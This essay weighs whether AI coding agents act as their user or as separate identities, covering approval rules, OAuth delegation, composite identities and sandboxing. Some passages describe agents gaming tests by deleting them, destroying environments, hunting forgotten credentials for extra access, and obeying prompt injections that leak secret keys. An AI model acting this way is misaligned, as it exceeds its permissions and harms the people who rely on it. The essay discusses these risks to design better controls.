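Nobody but Dana has looked at the change. If Dana wanted to send refunds to a friend's account, no colleague had a chance to notice. If Dana misunderstood how refunds work, that misunderstanding would have shaped both the prompt and the review. Under GitLab's rule, Dana is the author, so somebody else has to approve the change.

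The difference between asking an agent and asking a junior colleague is less obvious. If Dana asks a colleague to write the change, Dana can usually review it, and most companies would count that as two people. They are right to, because the colleague might notice where the refunds are going, refuse to write the code and tell a manager. If an agent declines, Dana can reword the request. GitLab's rule therefore depends on the agent not being independent of the person who directs it, rather than on the agent being as simple as a text editor.

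The same reasoning applies to agents that review code. If Dana writes a change by hand and an agent under Dana's direction approves it, only one person has been involved. But a rule based only on who started the agent would not cover a colleague who gave it further instructions partway through and then approved the result. To cover that colleague too, a company would have to treat everyone who prompted the agent as an author.

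GitLab's arrangement also shows that a company can hold the instrument view of authorship without recording every agent action as the user's. Dana's name is on the merge request, but the commits are under the service account's name.

### What "extension" could mean

Calling an agent an extension of its user can suggest that the agent is in some sense part of the user, not just the user's responsibility. Andy Clark and David Chalmers make a well-known argument of this kind in *The Extended Mind* (1998).

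Clark and Chalmers give the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. Inga wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto wants to go too, but he has to look up the address in his notebook first. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, and part of his mind is outside his head.

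They did not think that every handy object qualifies. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good candidate, and a coding agent has only some of them:

| Feature | Otto's notebook | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Otto rarely acts without consulting it | Present if the developer works with the agent all day |
| Easy access | Otto always carries it | Mostly present, apart from outages |
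| Automatic trust | Otto believes what he reads in it | Present only if the developer accepts its work unchecked |
| Earlier endorsement | Otto wrote the entries because he already accepted them | Absent for code that the developer has never seen |

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the earlier endorsement was necessary. Automatic trust matters more to their argument, and it is the biggest problem for the instrument view. A kernel contributor has to review everything an agent writes, as people do with someone else's work but not with their own memory. The Copilot users in Welter and colleagues' experiment who accepted code with minimal scrutiny were much closer to Otto. By this test, an agent becomes part of the developer's mind only when the developer stops checking it, but the accountability argument relies on that checking.

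Passing the test would not settle much about identity either. Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person could serve the same role as the notebook, as when someone relies on their partner's memory, but the partner is still a separate person. The thesis is about where thinking happens, and it has no obvious consequences for whose password a program should use.

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold applied the idea to AI in *AI Extenders* (2019), focusing on non-autonomous AI tools that people use as part of their own thinking. They placed these "extenders" on a scale, with systems only loosely connected to a person at one end and skills absorbed so completely that the person no longer needs the tool at the other.

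The Copilot of 2021, which could only make suggestions, fits their description quite well. An agent that Dana watches and interrupts fits less well. An agent that keeps working after Dana closes the editor, as agents in VS Code now can, is close to the loosely connected end of the scale. The word "extension" has therefore become less accurate as these products have become more capable.

### A tool that chooses its own means

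Torvalds prefers to compare agents with compilers. When the kernel developer Laurent Pinchart argued in October that the project still had to set expectations about AI, Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write his patches in assembly, the low-level language that compilers let programmers avoid. He expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. Levin had made the comparison more gently the year before. He described a language model as the next generation of "fancy compiler" and recalled that some programmers had once sneered at high-level languages too, according to LWN, a news site that covers the kernel.

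The main objection is that an agent decides how to do its job in a way that a compiler does not. Trent, who firmly supports human responsibility, accepts this difference. Programmers used to give software both a goal and a method, but they often give an agent only the goal. A compiler has to preserve what Dana's code does, so Dana does not need to read the machine code it produces. If Dana asks an agent to get rid of a failing test, the agent might fix the bug, weaken the test or delete it. All three satisfy the request as worded, so Dana has to read the result to find out what the agent did.

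The kernel's rules reflect this difference, despite Torvalds's comparison. Contributors have to review all AI-generated code, but not the output of gcc, the standard compiler. Under the original policy, they were also not supposed to list gcc as a tool.

Defenders of the instrument view can reply that people are often responsible for the actions of workers and systems that choose how to carry out a task. A delivery company usually has to pay when one of its drivers causes a crash at work, even though the driver chose the route. A company that operates an automated system is responsible for the system's mistakes even if it didn't plan each step. Trent also compares agents to employees, calling an agent something like a "fast, fluent, unpredictable intern with production access".

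The reply justifies holding humans responsible, but it doesn't fit the comparison with a compiler, because the delivery company is responsible for its driver while treating the driver as a separate person, much as the shop owner treats the cashier. A driver who might lose a job or a licence also has reasons to be careful. An agent has no such reasons, so all the care has to come from the people who direct it and decide what it can access.

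## The case that the agent is a separate actor

People who hold the separate-actor view think a coding agent should have its own identity, limits and entries in the record, even when a person answers for everything it does. This is somewhat how a delivery company treats its drivers. They don't have to believe that an agent is a person, or that it makes sense to blame an agent. They disagree with the instrument view mostly about access and records, and much less about responsibility.

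### Why an agent might need its own limits

A company decides what Dana's account can do partly from what it knows about Dana. It may let the account delete a test database because Dana knows which databases people are using and would ask before deleting one. An agent that runs under the account gets the same permission but doesn't have Dana's knowledge or habit of asking first.

In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in *Back to the Future* that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to a goal, and may delete whole datasets or codebases along the way. Even an agent with narrow permissions might find a forgotten login and use it to get more access.

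As with the failing test, the agent chooses how to reach the result Dana asked for. If she asks it to repair a broken test environment, it might delete the environment and build a new one, as Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly did with a system at AWS in December 2025.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, traces the problem to how people instruct agents. When Dana clicks "Delete" in an ordinary program, the click is clear evidence of what Dana wants. An agent may instead receive a sentence, a scanned invoice or a long email thread, and must infer both what the user wants and what the user has authorised.

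This is a good reason to limit agents more tightly than people, but it also makes the limits harder to write. Security specialists aim for "least privilege", which means giving each program only the access its task requires. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to do this for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable, and they leave the question open. If Dana can't say which files the agent will need, narrow permissions will sometimes block useful work, and broad ones will leave most of the risk in place.

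Prompt injection makes it even harder to treat everything an agent does as its user's act. Suppose Dana asks an agent to fix a bug, and the bug report, filed by a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to publish the project's secret keys. If the agent follows it, the stranger chose the action and the agent carried it out with access Dana had supplied. Dana may well be held responsible for the leak, but "Dana published the keys" is a poor description of it, and a log that showed only Dana's account would mislead investigators.

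South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that instructions to the model cannot be the main defence against attackers who try to take control of an agent. They distinguish limits on tasks, such as "only draft the report", from limits on resources, such as read-only access to one folder. Plain language suits task limits, but it is ambiguous and an attacker's text can override it. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits without a language model, so the folder stays read-only even if an attacker controls everything the model generates.

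South and colleagues suggest combining plain-language instructions with ordinary access controls. Dana might write "work on the billing project, but stay out of the financial records". A language model would turn that into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, Dana would check the list, and the access controls would enforce it. The researchers acknowledge that Dana might miss an error in the list, and that an attacker could target the model that writes it.

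None of this requires a separate identity as long as the agent stays on Dana's laptop, because a sandbox can limit a process that still has Dana's user ID. But a remote service such as GitHub or AWS receives a credential, and if the credential is Dana's, the service has no basis for treating the agent differently from Dana unless something along the way marks the request, as AWS's own MCP servers do.

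An agent is also hard to stop when it uses its user's credentials. If an agent with Dana's SSH key starts deleting branches, the company can revoke the key, but then Dana can't push code either, and the agent may still have Dana's cloud login. If the agent had its own credentials, the company could revoke those and Dana could keep working.

A user needs only a separate credential for an agent to be able to revoke its access without losing their own. The access token that Lee gives to sandboxed agents belongs to Lee's own GitHub account, and Lee can cancel it without losing any other login. A separate identity, however, lets a company set rules for agents as such. A company can forbid agents to approve changes, or list everything one agent did last month, only if its systems can identify which requests came from agents.

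### How the law handles acting for someone else

The instrument view owes some of its appeal to the thought that if Dana answers for the agent's acts, those acts must really be Dana's. The law of agency has long separated the two. It covers cases in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for them. (The agents in this body of law are people or companies.)

Say Ruth owns a café and authorises her manager, Omar, to spend up to $500 a week on supplies. Omar orders $300 of coffee in the café's name. Ruth has to pay for it because Omar had her authority, even though she has never spoken to the supplier. Her obligation doesn't depend on treating them as the same person. Omar signs his own name and owes her duties, and she can dismiss him.

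If Omar orders $2,000 of coffee, Ruth may have to pay for that too. Under the doctrine of "apparent authority", a principal can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider would think the agent had authority to perform. The supplier knew that Omar managed the café and had no way of knowing about the $500 limit. The doctrine saves suppliers from investigating every manager who places an order. Ruth may then be able to recover the money from Omar because he went beyond his instructions.

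The doctrine requires two parties. A court can ask whether Omar had authority, and whether he exceeded it, only because his acts do not automatically count as Ruth's.

A coding agent doesn't fit agency law very well. It is not a legal person, so it cannot owe Dana duties or pay damages. The American Law Institute's standard 2006 summary of US agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which is close to the instrument view. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will adapt the doctrine to AI. Agency law therefore can't establish that a coding agent is a separate party, but it clearly shows that someone can be answerable for an act they didn't perform.

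Calling an agent separate does not free its owner from responsibility. After a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. It lost because the chatbot was part of its website. South and colleagues take the case as a sign that companies may be liable for what their AI agents do. On responsibility, the ruling fits the instrument view. It did not depend on which account the chatbot used or what the airline's logs showed, so Air Canada could have given the chatbot a separate account and still lost.

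The doctrine of apparent authority also suggests requiring agents to present credentials that state their limits. Ruth's limit failed to protect her because the supplier couldn't see it. Dana is in a similar position after telling an agent "don't delete anything" and then letting it use Dana's login. If the agent tries to delete something, the service treats the request as Dana's and carries it out, because Dana is allowed to delete things. If the agent's own credential ruled out deletion, the service could refuse the request.

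South and colleagues call this "authenticated delegation". In their definition, a service must be able to verify three things:

- that it is dealing with an AI agent
- that the agent is acting for a specific person
- that the agent has the permissions it needs for the action

When a coding agent uses its user's login, the service can verify that the user has permission, but not that the user gave any of that permission to the agent.

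### Impersonation and delegation

Much of the technology for this is older than coding agents. OAuth is a standard that lets a program use somebody's account at a service without their password. If Dana lets an online calendar read an airline booking, the airline's login system gives the calendar a token, a piece of data (usually signed) that shows what the calendar may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an addition to the standard also known as RFC 8693, describes how a program can trade one token for another and distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a person.

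In impersonation, the program receives some or all of the person's rights, and the service cannot tell it apart from the person. In delegation, the program "still has its own identity", and the service recognizes it as the person's representative. An agent that pushes code with Dana's SSH key is impersonating Dana in this sense, even though Dana agreed to it and nobody meant to deceive GitHub.

How much an agent can do and whose name it acts under are separate settings. A token could let an agent impersonate Dana for only one minute or a single request, and Dana could delegate all of her access to an agent that acts under its own name. An agent that simply inherits Dana's account, however, acts under her name with all of her access.

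Here is how Dana's agent could obtain a token under delegation:

1. The agent's software contacts the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. It sends a "subject token", which represents Dana, and an "actor token", which represents the agent. It also names the service it wants to reach and the access it wants.
2. The server checks both tokens against the company's rules. Dana's token may contain a field called "may_act", which identifies a party that is allowed to act for Dana.
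3. If the rules allow it, the server issues a new token that names Dana and the agent.
4. The agent presents the new token to the service, which can take both names into account and record them.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The company's authorisation server | Who issued the token |
| aud | The company's code-hosting service | Which service should accept it |
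| exp | 15 minutes after issue | When it stops working |
| scope | Read code, create branches | What the holder may do |
| sub | dana@example.com | The person the agent is acting for |
| act | sub: coding-agent-7 | The party that is acting |

The "act" field makes this a delegation token. If the server left it out, the token would identify only Dana, and an agent using it would be impersonating Dana with the same limited rights.

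Step 1 is why an agent needs its own identity before it can act by delegation. If the software sends only a subject token, the standard allows only impersonation. An agent that has found Dana's login on a laptop has nothing to send as an actor token. The standard also lets the authorisation server issue an impersonation token even when it receives both tokens.

Agents often hand part of a job to other agents, and the "act" field can record that too. If Dana's coding agent passes the tests to a testing agent, the next token names the testing agent as the current actor and, inside that entry, lists the coding agent as an earlier actor. Services must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access, so the list is only a history and doesn't guarantee that the testing agent has fewer rights than the coding agent.

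South's white paper recommends narrowing rights at every handover and describes two ways to do it. The agents can get a narrower token from a central server each time, which keeps control in one place but takes longer. Or they can use tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. This is faster, but if Dana then withdraws the first agent's permission, there may be no quick way to tell every service that accepts the later tokens.

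Even the simple exchange has some of this weakness, because it creates no lasting link between the two tokens. Cancelling Dana's original token does not necessarily cancel the new one. Short lifetimes help, and one example token in the standard expires after a minute. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, because a fast program can do a lot in a minute before anyone stops it.

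*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes rechecking an agent's authority at each transaction instead of relying on a token issued earlier. The system would look it up in the same company record that governs human delegates. It would also reserve part of the agent's total allowance before issuing a single-use credential, so that simultaneous requests could not spend the same money twice.

South and colleagues build their own version from three tokens. One describes the user, one describes the agent, and the user signs a third that links them and sets the limits. The agent's token can also list what the agent cannot do. In their medical example, a doctor's text-only agent uses ordinary credentials to log in to a patient portal. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and provides all the records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes its diagnosis without the video, and the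 doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the login had included the agent's limitation, the portal could have alerted a person to watch the video. A separate identity is useful here even though nobody has misused access or is trying to assign blame.

Under the scheme, users may have to sign in again for every service an agent works with, much as they do when they set up a new email program. The company that runs the login system could also track what a person's agents do across many services, which would reveal a lot about the person.

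The standards are also incomplete. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an April proposal by one engineer, points out that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to use the "act" field across different kinds of token. Two services could both support delegation and still describe the same agent differently. South similarly warns that the identity products companies such as Microsoft and Okta now sell for agents have only limited ability to work with one another.

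Official bodies mostly favour separate identities for agents. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. In the same article, industry commentator Surace says that "every agent should have a human owner". NIST's August post likewise says agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. NIST's recommendation therefore keeps a person attached to the agent, consistent with the accountability argument.

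NIST has not yet worked out the details. Its February concept paper lists software development among the uses NIST might study. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to that paper. In November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still collecting comments, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", has replaced "AI" on much of the page).

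### GitHub's cloud agent

Two large code-hosting companies already give some of their agents a separate identity. GitHub does this for its cloud agent, which it compares to a teammate with a separate laptop. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, published in March 2026, Copilot is the author of every commit the agent makes, and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. Each commit message also links to the agent's session log, so a reviewer can look up how the agent arrived at a strange change.

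This reverses the usual order in an editor, where the commit names the developer as author and may also mention the agent. It also resembles what the pairing tools did for Fred and Jim, except that GitHub's system adds the second name automatically.

Naming Copilot as the author could let Dana approve a change that Dana had asked for. GitLab's authorship rule addresses this problem, while GitHub prevents it with a rule about approvals. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a project requires approvals, the requester's approval of Copilot's pull request "won't count toward the required number", and somebody else has to approve it.

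Suppose Dana's project requires one approval. Dana assigns a bug to Copilot, reads the fix and approves it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval and won't merge the fix. The merge can go ahead once a colleague, Sam, approves it. If the project required two approvals, Dana would need Sam and one more person.

GitHub's rule weakens one of the better arguments for the instrument view. GitHub names the agent as author, but its rule gives the same protection as GitLab's because it depends on who asked for the work rather than whose name is on it. Neither company treats the agent as an independent colleague of the person who gave it the task.

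A second precaution applies to workflows, the automatic jobs that build and test a project on GitHub's servers and can have access to the project's secrets. When Copilot pushes changes to a pull request, workflows don't run by default until a person has looked at the changes and clicked a button, although a project can turn this precaution off. GitHub can apply this rule because it can distinguish Copilot's push from Dana's, which it couldn't do if the agent used Dana's key.

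In June 2026, GitHub partly blurred the distinction by changing its author searches. According to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, a search for a user's pull requests now also returns those that Copilot opened on that user's behalf. A new dashboard lists the author of such a pull request as "username with Copilot" instead of only Copilot. GitHub changed searches on its website and mobile app first and scheduled the same change to its APIs for July.

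GitHub did this so that people could find all the pull requests they are responsible for with a single search. That is sensible, since Dana needs to keep track of the agent's work. But the search still uses the word "author", which implies who did the work, although the results now show who is responsible for it. A manager who counts pull requests by author to see how much Dana writes will count Copilot's work as well. The commits still list Copilot as the author, so anyone who checks them can see what it wrote.

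### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab gives its agents a separate identity to limit their access as well as to keep a record. The agents run in "flows", which are automated sequences of steps. When a company enables a flow for a project, GitLab creates a service account for the flow and adds it to the project as a Developer. A Developer can generally write code but, unlike a Maintainer, can't change many of the project's settings.

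When Dana starts a flow, GitLab combines Dana's identity with the service account's for that run. Two rules then determine what the flow can do:

- It can reach a project only if Dana has access to it and the company has added the service account to it.
- In each of those projects, it has Dana's role or the service account's role, whichever is more restrictive.

Suppose Dana is a Maintainer on projects A, B and C, and the service account is a Developer on projects B, C and D:

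| Project | Dana's role | Service account's role | What the flow can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maintainer | None | Nothing |
| B | Maintainer | Developer | Act as a Developer |
| C | Maintainer | Developer | Act as a Developer |
| D | None | Developer | Nothing |

Dana is a Maintainer on projects A, B and C, and the agent's own account is a Developer on B, C and D. When the agent works for Dana, it can access only the projects they share, B and C, and it has the lower of their two roles, Developer. If it had used Dana's login instead, it would have been a Maintainer on A, B and C.

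The user's rights also limit the flow. Say Sam is a Reporter on project B, a role that can read code but not push it. If the flow ran on the service account's rights alone, Sam could ask it to push code anyway. The service account would be a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file. Under the composite identity, a flow that Sam starts has only a Reporter's rights on B.

Prompt injection is still a danger inside the overlap. If Dana starts a flow to fix a bug in project B, the flow can also reach project C, even if Dana has never run a flow there. A malicious bug report in B could steer the agent into changing code in C. Each time the company adds the service account to another project, the overlap grows for everybody who can work on that project. A company that wants to keep B and C apart has to control which projects the service account belongs to, because the composite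 identity limits access by person and project but not by task.

GitLab's design has a larger gap in the editor, where pair-programming products began. The composite identity applies to flows and agents that execute on "runners", the machines that carry out a project's automated jobs, but not to GitLab's Agentic Chat, either on the website or in an editor. If Dana asks a flow to write tests, the service account signs the commits and the two rules limit the flow's access, but neither protection applies if Dana asks for the same tests in an editor's chat panel.

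GitHub has the same division between its cloud agent and Copilot in the editor. Both companies introduced the separate identity where they control the computer the agent runs on. On their own servers, they can create an account for the agent and keep personal logins out of its reach. That is harder on a laptop where Dana is already logged in to everything.

### A label or a barrier

A sceptic could say that a separate name would achieve very little on such a laptop. Suppose Dana gives the agent its own GitHub account and has it sign its commits as "Dana's agent". The agent still runs under Dana's user ID, so it can use Dana's keys and push under Dana's name. The agent can ignore the new identity, which makes it much like the voluntary labels that some agents put on commits.

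The objection is correct about shared operating-system accounts, and NIST makes a similar point. It accepts that many developers prefer to work locally, but says that giving an agent local account access lets it impersonate the user and act with very broad access. This undermines "non-repudiation", the ability to show who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it. NIST's advice for local agents includes sandboxes and tightly controlled containers as well as identities.

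So an identity is a barrier only if something outside the agent's control enforces it. The label and the barrier can come separately, as several arrangements for Dana's agent show:

| | Dana's full access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as Dana | An agent in the terminal with no sandbox | A sandboxed agent that uses Dana's GitHub login through a proxy |
| Recorded under another name | An agent that signs commits with its own name but can use all of Dana's keys | A GitLab flow with a composite identity |

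Labeling an agent's actions with its own name is somewhat useful even if nothing stops the agent from acting under someone else's. Most agents are not trying to hide, so if they normally use their own names, the record will usually be right. But the label is unreliable in the cases that matter most to an investigator, such as when an attacker has taken control of the agent or when the agent finds that Dana's login works and its own does not.

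Windows offers one way to restrict an agent's access as well as give it a separate name. In a Windows 11 preview that began in late 2025, Microsoft gave agents their own accounts, separate from the user's. An agent works in its own session and can initially reach little of the user's data, though the user can give it access to certain folders, such as Documents or Downloads. The agent can't read the rest of the user's files just because the user can.

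Microsoft left the feature off by default and designed it for assistants that operate ordinary applications while the user does something else. It doesn't automatically cover a coding agent that Dana starts from an editor. But it shows that a personal computer's operating system can treat an agent as a separate user.

Dana could do something similar on the Linux laptop by creating a second account, running the agent under it and sharing only the project folder with it. With the usual file permissions, the kernel would stop the agent from opening Dana's private SSH key or using Dana's ssh-agent socket. This setup is a nuisance to maintain because the agent can't use the tools and settings in Dana's private home folder, and Dana has to log it in to each service separately. If Dana takes a shortcut and logs it in to GitHub as Dana, GitHub will record everything the agent does there under Dana's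 name, even though the laptop keeps the two accounts separate.

NIST expects consumers to keep sharing their logins with agents unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path." Developers are just as likely to be in a hurry, though they may understand the risk better than most consumers.

### What separate identities leave unsolved

An agent with narrow limits tends to ask for permission more often, because it keeps reaching those limits. NIST compares these repeated requests to an attack on login systems in which the attacker sends repeated sign-in prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent that constantly asks for access can teach Dana to click "allow" without reading. The record will then show that Dana approved the action, even though Dana paid no attention to it.

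Agents that work for several people are another difficulty. If Dana and Sam both give instructions to one agent in a team chat, it is not obvious whose rights the agent should have. With Dana's rights, it could show Sam files that Sam is not allowed to see. With only the rights they share, it may be unable to finish work that Dana could do alone. South found no popular protocol that supports shared agents. GitLab's composite identity avoids the question by tying each run to the person who started it.

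Somebody also has to remove separate identities. When Dana leaves, the company closes Dana's account, and any agent that depended on it loses access too. An agent with its own account keeps its access until somebody closes that account. South compares retiring such an agent to an employee's departure, since the company has to delete the agent's identity, notify every connected service and hand over the agent's responsibilities. If nobody does this, the company is left with a working login that has no owner. NIST warns that another agent might find and use this kind of forgotten credential.

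## Did the product framing or the operating system set the default?

GitHub and GitLab built separate identities for agents that run on their servers, but their agents in the editor still act as the developer. One explanation is that companies presented the agent as a partner at the user's own keyboard, which made it seem natural for the agent to use the user's account. The other is that programs on a personal computer have long run as the person who started them, and nobody made an exception for agents.

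If the product framing mattered most, agents that aren't called pair programmers should tend to get their access in other ways, but if the operating system's older convention did, they should still act as their user wherever a user is already logged in.

### How the name could have mattered

The case that the product framing set the default starts in 2021, when Copilot could only suggest code. Making it an editor extension suited the idea of a partner sitting beside the developer. It also gave Copilot the same permissions as VS Code, long before it had much use for them. When Copilot began to run commands in 2025, it already had the access it needed.

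Automatic updates made the change easier to miss. According to Microsoft's *Extension Marketplace*, VS Code installs new versions of extensions automatically. In March 2025 GitHub announced that agent mode could now run a project's build tasks automatically, and developers who didn't want this had to change a setting. VS Code asks people to confirm that they trust an extension's publisher, but only the first time they install something from that publisher. When version 1.97 introduced this prompt, VS Code counted the publishers of all previously installed extensions as trusted.

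Developers had some choice. To try the February preview, they had to download a test version of VS Code, turn on a setting and pick "Agent" from a menu. At companies with a business plan, an administrator had to allow it first. Nikolic noted that terminal commands needed the user's approval. Microsoft's *Agent mode for every developer* (2025) dates the rollout to all VS Code users to early April. These choices covered a feature or a single command, but nobody asked Dana whether Copilot should have her access, because that access had come with the extension.

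That is a gap in consent, but Copilot's name didn't cause it. VS Code would have treated a spelling checker the same way if it had started running commands.

The name might still have made developers less likely to notice the gap. In the February announcement, GitHub said that "Copilot" reflected a belief that AI is always on the developer's side. Nikolic described agent mode as a collaborator that kept the developer in control. Someone who hears this has little reason to wonder whose credentials the collaborator is using. This explanation is plausible, but supporting it would require evidence that developers would otherwise have objected, and most had not objected to extensions with the same access.

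### What developers asked for in 2018

On 17 June 2018, three years before Copilot's first preview, a developer calling themselves PowerWeb5 (2018) asked Microsoft to let users control what VS Code extensions could do, in *Extension Permissions, Security Sandboxing & Update Management Proposal*. The main example was Chrome, which shows users an extension's riskier permissions before they install it and prompts them again if an update needs more. PowerWeb5 wanted VS Code to do the same, with dangerous permissions off by default and a way to refuse an update and keep the old version.

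Under that system, Copilot would probably have needed Dana's permission to start programs before agent mode could run its first command. Once she agreed, the commands would still have run under her account rather than under a separate identity for Copilot.

The user yume-chan replied that enforcing permissions would require a sandbox. VS Code didn't have one for extensions, and extensions could depend on outside programs written in any language, so yume-chan expected the work to take months. In April 2019 another user, phil294, worried that any extension could use its next update to read a developer's SSH keys and send them to somebody else, and found it strange "how few users actually care". Copilot's name can't explain that indifference, because Copilot did not exist yet. The request was still open at the end of 2024.

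In *UntrustIDE*, a paper for the 2024 NDSS security conference, Lin, Koishybayev and colleagues later examined what VS Code extensions do with this access and confirmed that they run without a sandbox. The researchers assumed that the extensions' developers were honest and looked for mistakes an outsider could exploit. Of the 43,436 extensions they collected in January 2023, 25,402 contained code to analyse. They traced whether text that an attacker might control, such as a project's settings file or a reply from a website, could end up in a command or a file.

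The researchers built working attacks against 21 extensions with more than 6 million installations combined. That is a tiny share of the extensions, and the researchers say such flaws are not pervasive. But each attack let an outsider use the developer's access through a non-malicious extension, much as prompt injection lets an outsider use it through an agent.

Edirimannage, Elvitigala and colleagues (2024), in *Developers Are Victims Too*, studied 52,880 extensions and found that 5.6% of them, or 2,969, behaved suspiciously. The figure is easy to misread:

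| What the researchers found | Extensions |
|---|---|
| Software packages with known security flaws | 2,620 |
| Source code sent over the internet | 108 |
| Malware warnings from at least four antivirus engines | 26 |
| Direct access to SSH private keys or cloud access tokens | 14 |

Most of the 2,969 extensions were counted because they contained outdated or flawed packages, and only 26 met the researchers' standard for calling an extension file malicious. Of the 108 that sent source code elsewhere, 78 sent it to language models, as AI coding assistants ordinarily do. The 14 that directly accessed keys and tokens are more worrying, and nothing in VS Code stopped them or warned the developer.

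Both teams collected their extensions in 2023, before Copilot had an agent mode, so the wide access they describe was not introduced to accommodate agents. Edirimannage and colleagues suspect that Microsoft left extensions unrestricted to attract more of them and increase VS Code's market share. They also think fixing the problem would require a complete redesign. They are guessing at Microsoft's motives from outside, but both reasons would apply to a spelling checker as much as to an AI assistant.

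Microsoft has recently become more careful about updates. In May 2026 a compromised version of an extension called Nx Console put developers' credentials at risk, and the blogger Vivian Voss advised anyone who had installed it to replace every credential reachable from the machine. VS Code 1.123, released on 3 June, waits two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension, which gives people time to catch a malicious one. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) reports that trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI are exempt, so Copilot's updates still arrive immediately. One online commenter responded by proposing a sandbox with explicit permissions, as PowerWeb5 had eight years earlier.

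### A terminal agent without the name

Anthropic's Claude Code is a useful comparison because it started as a terminal program, with no editor extension to inherit access from. It was also described differently. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Claude Code*, its original developer, Boris Cherny, compared it to a Unix utility, one of the small command-line programs that people combine to do larger jobs. Yet Claude Code still runs commands "as your user" by default, according to makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox*.

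In Cherny's account, Claude Code began as an experiment with ways to use Anthropic's models, and there was "no master plan". An early version looked at what music he was listening to. He then let it use the terminal and write code, found it very useful, and shared it with colleagues. His account doesn't mention a decision that the agent should act as the developer, and none was needed, because a program started in a terminal automatically gets the access of the person who started it.

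The team later considered isolating Claude Code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Orosz (2025) reports in *How Claude Code is built* that whether to do so was a major design decision, and that the team chose to run Claude Code directly on the user's computer because that was simpler. Cherny told Latent Space that he would ideally always run code in a container, but that this takes a lot of work and most people wouldn't do it.

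Claude Code's makers gave simplicity and convenience as their reasons, neither of which depends on the idea of a partner. But the interviews are weak evidence about the framing, because they mainly cover where the agent runs, not why its work should carry the user's name. Copilot, a pair-programmer product, was already three years old when Cherny built his prototype, and his team used and liked rival coding tools. They may have absorbed the expectation that a coding agent acts as its user without ever using the phrase "pair programmer".

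Anthropic has since built another agent for the same kind of computer and made a different choice. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code needs access to the user's files, shell and network to be of much use. At launch, Anthropic thought it could rely on approval prompts because most users were developers, who can read a command and judge its risks. Users of Claude Cowork, which does general office work, are much less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic made Cowork run code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a limited token for each session. That token can be cancelled without affecting the user's credentials.

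A personal computer's operating system makes it easiest to give an agent all of its user's access, but Cowork shows that a company can avoid this with extra work. Anthropic did that work when it doubted that users could supervise the agent.

This gives some support to the framing, but not to the name. Pair programming includes an expert who watches the work and can step in. Anthropic relied on a similar view of its users when it launched Claude Code, though it called the product something else.

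### One brand in two places

Copilot offers the most telling comparison, because GitHub sells two kinds of agent under the same name. It announced both on the same day in February 2025. Agent mode would work in the editor, while a cloud agent, then called Project Padawan, would be like a new contributor to the project. GitHub's documentation, including GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describe what the cloud agent became:

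| | Agent mode in the editor | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Usually the developer's computer | A temporary, firewalled environment |
| What GitHub has called it | A "peer programmer" and a "pair programmer" | A contributor and an "additional coding resource" |
| Where it can push code | Anywhere the developer's login can | Only branches whose names begin with "copilot/" |
| Author of its commits | Normally the developer | Copilot |

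Whether a Copilot agent acts as the developer depends on where it runs. An agent on the developer's laptop can start work with the logins already there. A new machine on GitHub's servers has none, so GitHub has to decide what access to give the agent. If the Copilot brand had set the default, both agents would act as the developer.

GitHub also followed an older convention for a related product. Its *Under the hood* (2026), about running agents in a project's automatic workflows, says that GitHub treats them "as an extension of the CI/CD model". CI/CD means building, testing and releasing software automatically. These jobs often run when no developer is logged in, so companies were used to giving them their own tokens and permissions. Agents on servers followed the conventions for build jobs, while agents in editors followed those for editor extensions.

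The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because GitHub also changed the description. It presented the editor agent as a programming partner and the cloud agent as a contributor, so the framing could also explain why each agent got the identity it did. Supervision differed too, since developers were supposed to watch the editor agent as it worked but could assign an issue to the cloud agent and do something else.

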